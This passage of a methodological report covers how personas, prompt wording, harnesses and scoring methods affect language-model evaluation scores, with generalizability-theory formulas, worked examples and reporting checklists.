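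The default character can drift too. Lu and colleagues saw little drift in coding conversations, but those were much shorter than the sessions in which coding agents now work. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed coding sessions for up to 1,500 steps and tested 23 models from ten organisations. Some models drifted almost immediately, some after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Neither the company that made a model nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted how much it drifted. Compacting the context, which replaces a long history with a shorter one, did not reliably restore the original character. Testing an assistant only early in a session is therefore not enough to show how it behaves later.

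### Personas as predictions of individual people

Researchers also use personas to stand in for real people. This is a harder test than recognising a character, because the model has to predict what a particular person will do.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, ran this test on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. For each response a participant made, they scored the model as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that response. Lower scores are better, and raising p from 0.50 to 0.55 lowers the score from 0.69 to 0.60.

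In the persona condition, the transcript followed a short interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, and any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results on record. The benefit ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. It was equally small for base and instruction-tuned models, including in experiments on development, where age is known to matter.

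The tasks may partly explain this result. In one, participants decide whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are English words, and a person's gender or nationality is little help in predicting which key they will press next. The participant's earlier responses in the transcript may also already contain most of what the description would add. The result is therefore strong evidence against short descriptions as a general method for predicting individuals, but weaker evidence about richer personas used for questions of opinion.

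Richer personas do better on some measures. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes agents built from interviews with real people. They scored 0.83 for accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, compared with 0.74 for agents given only demographic details. A score of 1 would mean that an agent's answers matched a person's as closely as the person's own answers, given two weeks apart, matched each other. The interview agents scored only 0.66 on economic games, so they again predicted stated opinions better than choices.

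Accuracy alone can be misleading, because people often give similar answers. Suppose five people rate an item 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Predicting 4 for everybody gives an average error of 0.4 points, or an accuracy of 90% on a five-point scale, without any information about the individuals. Predicting 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 gives an accuracy of 75% but ranks the five people correctly.

In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), personas with detailed information about each person were not significantly more accurate than those with only demographics (0.748 versus 0.746, p = 0.37); random answers scored 0.629. But the detailed personas did markedly better on correlation, which measures whether they captured differences between people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also warns that a model can achieve a low average error by staying close to what most people would say. GPT-4 was the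 most convincing exception in that paper, but only for some traits.

Groups are easier to predict than individuals because errors about particular people can cancel out. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia and Sharma, 2026) found that personas brought the overall distribution of answers closer to the human one, especially on stable attributes and values. The personas were still poor at predicting individuals and did worst on rare or subjective responses. A persona can therefore help estimate how a population will answer a common question, but it is not a reliable guide to what one customer or patient will do.

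### Which behaviours personas do move

Besides writing style, personas can change refusals and moral judgements, as Hu and colleagues found with a safety monitor and Fitz and colleagues found with a disagreeable character. Personas can also change choices in games. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) kept the payoffs of strategic games constant and varied only the description of the players. Different descriptions led to different actions and different equilibria, which are outcomes where no player gains by changing strategy alone.

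A persona's effect on behaviour depends heavily on what its description contains. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tested persona instructions in the board game Ludo, where a player can capture an opponent's piece or move to safety. Most instructions had weak effects. The greedy persona worked best, probably because it set a concrete goal, advancing towards home, while "be aggressive" only named a style. An instruction to play safely made Claude Haiku capture more often, in 88% of the relevant positions instead of 66%, perhaps because the model treated capturing as the safe move. A tester who checked only whether the model called itself cautious would have missed the increase in captures.

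*Consistent but Biased* (2026) reviews earlier work that supports the same distinction. The story around a task explained several times more of the variation in behaviour than the persona did, and the persona effects that carried over from one story to another came from descriptions whose words corresponded to actions. This may be why "agreeable" had so little effect in the conformity task. Someone can be kind and still disagree, so the word doesn't specify whether the model should switch its answer.

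But a persona that names the exact action, such as "turn over few cards", hardly tests character, because the model only has to follow an instruction. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) uses a design between these extremes. Each persona states an attitude to risk and an intention for handling risky choices, but never mentions the task, which is to find food while avoiding predators. The agents have to learn the dangers over 120 trials and apply the intention themselves.

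A tester can also vary the strength of a trait and see whether behaviour changes with it. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) does this with the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of $100 to share with an anonymous coworker. It uses pairs of prompts for the two ends of a trait, such as honesty, and sets the model at points between them. A gradual change in the amount shared is better evidence that the trait setting controls behaviour than a difference between two extreme prompts, which a single word in one of the prompts could cause.

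When a persona seems to have no effect, a direct instruction can show whether the task could have detected one. In the conformity task, the tester could tell the model to adopt the user's opinion whenever the two disagree. If the model still doesn't switch, the persona's null result means little, because the task can't register even an explicit instruction. If the model does switch, it can change its behaviour on this task, but the persona didn't make it do so.

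## Designing and reporting a test when the prompt affects the score

When one model outscores another under a single prompt, the difference may come from the models or from how well the prompt suits each. A tester can separate these causes by giving both models the same questions under several prompts. Which prompts and questions to use depends on what the tester wants to claim.

### Stating the claim

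A score of 70% on 200 questions can support a claim about those 200 questions or about all similar questions. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The score is the same either way, but the broader claim has a larger margin of error because a different 200 questions might have been easier or harder.

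*Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives a formula for the size of this margin. If a tester asks n questions k times each, the variance of the score is

(μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n

Here μ is the model's average probability of answering correctly, and σ² is the variance of that probability across questions. The term with nk comes from differences between runs, and σ²/n comes from the choice of questions. For a claim about a fixed set of questions, only the nk term applies. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for 200 questions, with μ = 0.7 and an invented σ² of 0.1.

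| Answers per question | Claim about these 200 questions | Claim about all similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

Asking every question ten times makes the score on those questions precise but leaves most of the uncertainty about how the model would score on other questions. NIST warns that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy (on the questions in the test) but not in generalized accuracy (across the wider pool of similar questions).

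The claim should also name the ability that the test measures. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmark articles with a team of 29 experts and found that 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. One of the review's eight recommendations is to keep unrelated skills from affecting the score. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a specific output format, so Bean and colleagues advise testing formatting separately or allowing retries. For GSM8K, which requires arithmetic as well as reasoning, they suggest letting the model answer with an expression such as 3 × (16 − 7) and having the scoring program calculate the result.

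The source of the questions can also limit what a score shows. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score on them doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers. The review itself covers only conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out many benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

### Choosing prompts that fit the claim

To measure a default score, the tester should use the product's own system prompt, settings and software. To support a claim about users in general, the tester should use a set of wordings that users could plausibly write. If the test is about personas or demonstrations, the tester should compare the results for each one, because averaging them would hide the effect being studied.

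Researchers comparing different wordings of a prompt should keep the task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method the same in every version, as Messing (2026) requires in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% under four wordings, and the wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and a length limit cut off many of the responses. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance to 70%. Messing excluded this version because it had changed the answer format.

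Testers can use a language model to write some of the wordings. Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 generate more than 200 instructions per task on average for two of their benchmarks. People judged 90% of the instructions correct for one benchmark and 84% for the other. On nearly all the tasks, removing the incorrect instructions barely changed how the models ranked.

### Generalizability theory

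Psychologists analyse such tests with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. It separates the variation in scores by cause. The cleanest design is fully crossed, meaning that every model answers every question under every prompt.

For model m in context c, averaged over the questions, the score is

X_mc = μ + ν_m + ν_c + ν_mc

Here μ is the overall average, ν_m is how much better or worse the model does than average, and ν_c is how much easier or harder the context makes the test for all models. The interaction ν_mc is how much a context helps or hurts one model in particular. The variances of ν_m, ν_c and ν_mc are σ_m², σ_c² and σ_mc². With a single run, the interaction also includes random variation between runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which applies the theory to tests with AI judges, uses three runs for this reason.

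A context that lowers every model's score by five points doesn't affect their ranking. When a tester compares models, the error therefore comes only from the interaction, and averaging over n_c contexts reduces it. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences between models:

G = σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_mc²/n_c)

A coefficient near 1 means new contexts would probably give the same ranking, and one near 0 means the ranking depends on the contexts in the test. A claim about the level of a score, such as "this model gets at least 70%", also depends on how difficult the contexts are, so σ_c²/n_c is added to the error in the denominator.

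Questions add error in the same way. With n_i questions, the error variance for a comparison is

σ_mc²/n_c + σ_mi²/n_i + σ_mci²/(n_c n_i)

where σ_mi² is the variance due to some questions suiting one model more than another, and σ_mci² is what remains. Adding questions does nothing to reduce σ_mc²/n_c, and adding prompts does nothing to reduce σ_mi²/n_i.

### An example with two models and four prompts

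Suppose two models answer the same questions under four prompts, with these percentage scores.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78 | 70 | 66 | 74 | 72 |
| Model B | 72 | 71 | 70 | 71 | 71 |
| A minus B | 6 | −1 | −4 | 3 | 1 |

Both models score highest with prompt 1, where model A leads by 6 points, and lowest with prompt 3, where A trails by 4. Across the four prompts, A leads by an average of 1 point. The four differences have a standard deviation of 4.4, so their average has a standard error of 4.4/√4, or 2.2 points. With so few prompts, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way, from −6 to +8 points, so the test does not establish which model is better.

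An analysis of variance estimates σ_mc² as 9.7, σ_c² as 4.0 and σ_m² as −1.9. A variance can't be negative, so testers conventionally replace a negative estimate with zero, which makes G zero too. All the observed difference between A and B could therefore come from the choice of prompts. But two models are too few to estimate σ_m² well, so this result doesn't prove that A and B are equally good.

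The same figures help in planning a larger test. The standard error of the difference with n_c prompts is √(2σ_mc²/n_c), and *Ask Which, Not How Good* multiplies this by 1.96 to get the smallest difference a test can reliably detect. Detecting a lead of 2 points would take about 19 prompts here, and a lead of 1 point about 75.

Those numbers apply to a fixed set of questions. Suppose A's lead also varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the test has 400 questions. If the tester wants to generalize to similar questions, the choice of questions contributes a standard error of 30/√400, or 1.5 points. Even with 75 prompts, the total standard error would be √(0.5² + 1.5²), or 1.6 points, so a lead of 1 point would still be doubtful and the tester would need more questions.

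### What the variance looks like in real tests

A small pilot study can show where more testing would help most. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that models recommend, uses the standard two steps. A generalizability study estimates the variances, and a decision study then uses them to predict how reliable the result would be with more runs or more models.

In Messing's analysis of MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, so adding questions was the best use of a small budget. Once all 200 questions were in use, spreading further requests over several wordings cut the error to about half that of a single wording. Asking each question three times was much less efficient.

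The priorities were different for AILuminate, a safety test on which three AI judges rated each answer. Differences among the judges accounted for 73% of the variance, including disagreements over particular answers and different responses to wording. Rewording the judges' instructions had almost no effect shared by all three. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% but cost nine times as much.

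Collecting more data under one setup can make a tester overconfident. In simulations by Messing, a single judge compared models using a single wording. With 2,000 comparisons, the 95% intervals contained the average result over all judges and wordings in only 78% of the simulations, because the extra data had narrowed the intervals around that one judge's verdict.

When a test has a model act as an agent, the harness is often a larger concern than the prompt's wording. The harness is the software that passes the task to the model, provides any tools and decides what stays in the context. Messing reanalysed results for 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The published uncertainty intervals, which reflect only variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. When the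 intervals also included variation between tasks and harnesses, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

The interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When two models are compared under one harness, this interaction alone gives the difference between their scores a standard error of 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points. A gap of less than 10 points could therefore easily disappear under another harness.

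The coefficient G can be very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models across four safety benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software around a model). The interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8% of the variance. Three alternative analyses gave values of 0.58, 0.37 and 0 for G, and all three 95% intervals started at zero and reached at least 0.75. These data can't support an overall safety ranking, because a model that looked safe on one benchmark could look much less safe on another.

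### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Some apparent prompt sensitivity comes from the way the tester reads the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. For the multiple-choice tests, they first took each open model's answer to be the option it gave the highest probability. With this method, Gemma 2 9B scored between 25% and 90% on school science questions depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they instead let the model write its answer and had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare it with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average correlation between the templates' rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

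A scoring program can do as well as an AI judge if it recognises different ways of writing the same answer. On MATH, a program that simplifies expressions before comparing them gave rankings as stable as the judge's, with an average correlation of 0.96 for both.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. Their evidence is strong for average scores but weaker for individual answers. People who checked a sample of answers found that the template changed whether the answer was right on 27% of the questions overall and on 48% of those from GPQA Diamond. A scoring program's misreadings can't explain these changes, because people found them by reading the answers. On GPQA Diamond, the rankings of the four open models correlated at only 0.50 even when the AI judge did the scoring.

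*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in eight benchmarks with typos, odd spacing, extra characters, added phrases and paraphrases, and found that newer models are still sensitive to some of these changes. For six multiple-choice benchmarks, the table shows the average drop in score, in percentage points, from the original questions to the worst version of each kind of change.

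| Model | Typos and other changes to words | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 0.5 |

Except for GPT-5's, the paraphrase results fit the view of Hua and colleagues. The larger drops come from damaged text, which can be harder to understand even when no information is missing. Typos belong in a test meant to predict performance on real users' messages, but they are a poor choice for comparing polite ways of asking the same question.

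Romanou and colleagues also report that altering the questions can account for up to half of a model's variance. This is variance in whether individual answers are right, not in average scores, and it includes random variation because they ran each version only once. Suppose a model always gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, always gets 100 wrong, and gets the other 100 right under half the wordings. Wording then causes about 20% of the variance in individual answers, but if the 100 questions change independently, the total score has a standard deviation of only about 0.5 percentage points.

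### Summarising scores from many prompts

In the example above, the model's average score is 85%. It answers 80% of the questions correctly under every wording and 90% correctly under at least one. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting all three scores. A company whose product must give dependable answers needs the 80% figure. The 90% figure is closer to a best elicited score, though on a multiple-choice test it will include some lucky guesses.

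In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues proposed summaries for different uses. A developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product needs the maximum, and the average suits someone who wants to know how well a model copes with different wordings. Their combined score is meant for choosing a model for many tasks:

combined = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

With scores written as fractions, model A gets 0.78 × (1 − 0.06), or 0.733, and model B gets 0.72 × (1 − 0.01), or 0.713. A ranks higher, but the formula gives no margin of error, and how it weighs the maximum against the average is only a convention, so the full list of scores is more informative.

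The best score among many prompts is also too high when each prompt is tested on only a few questions. Mizrahi and colleagues tested each instruction on 100 questions. At 70% accuracy, a score on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.6 points. If 240 instructions were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 13 points above the average by chance. The researchers therefore advise choosing a prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another.

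The prompt that scores best can also change when the evaluation is repeated. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026), the prompt that won most often typically came first in no more than 60% of the repeated evaluations, even with 200 examples in each.

Picking the best result can mislead readers if the report omits the number of attempts. Singh and colleagues documented in 2025 that Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before launching the model. If 27 versions are equally good, the best will score about two standard deviations above the average by chance. If the standard deviation of the noise is 2 points, the best score will be about 4 points too high.

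### One model under two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two main scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries over only the model's own notes, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter, which also carries over the model's reasoning. The table gives the scores at four of the six reasoning-effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
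|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness and by about 3 with the Provider Adapter. A tester who varied the effort setting under only one harness would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

The 62.7% score is useful for comparing Astra with other models under the same minimal interface, but it doesn't show the most Astra can do. The 99.9% score is evidence of what Astra can do with the context management OpenAI designed for it, so it is a better guide to a product that uses those features. It is the highest of six scores, but all six were at least 96.7%, so choosing the best made little difference. Because 99.9% is so close to the maximum, comparing it with a future model's score can't show how much better that model is.

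Many reports, including earlier coverage by the technology news site TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Under that harness, the gap between the models is 54.9 points instead of 92.1. The comparison left out Sol's score with the Provider Adapter, so it can't show whether the adapter helps both models equally. OpenAI reported 38.3% for Sol with similar settings, but on a different set of games, the public ones.

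Neither score settles whether Astra has general intelligence. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra does, because the games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world.

### Reporting checklist for ability tests

- **Claim:** the ability, the kind of questions, and whether the result is a default score, a best elicited score or a range across prompts.
- **Model and harness:** the exact version, date, randomness and reasoning settings, tools, and what stays in the context.
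- **Prompts:** the full text of every prompt, including the system prompt and any demonstrations in their order.
- **Selection:** how many prompts and settings the tester tried, and which separate questions they used to choose among them.
- **Scores:** each model's result under each prompt, as well as the average.
- **Scoring:** the rule or judge, the number of refused, cut-off and unreadable answers, and the result of a check by hand.
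- **Uncertainty:** a margin for the difference between models, with a statement of whether it covers questions, prompts, runs and judges.

### Reporting checklist for questionnaires

- **Claim:** whether the scores compare personas, models, or models with people, and whether they describe a default or an assigned character.
- **Administration:** the questionnaire's version and language, the direction of the rating scale, the item orders, and whether each item had a fresh context.
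- **Persona:** its full text, and the change from the no-persona baseline in rating points.
- **Answers:** whether the prompt forced a choice, how the tester read the rating, and how often the model refused.
- **Response bias:** separate averages for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.
- **Reliability:** the statistic, and whether it comes from different personas, models or repeated runs.
- **Behaviour:** the task and its result in a separate conversation, if the report claims that the score predicts what the model does.
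- **Uncertainty:** what the margin leaves out. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, gives intervals for the choice of scenarios and states that they don't cover changes in wording.
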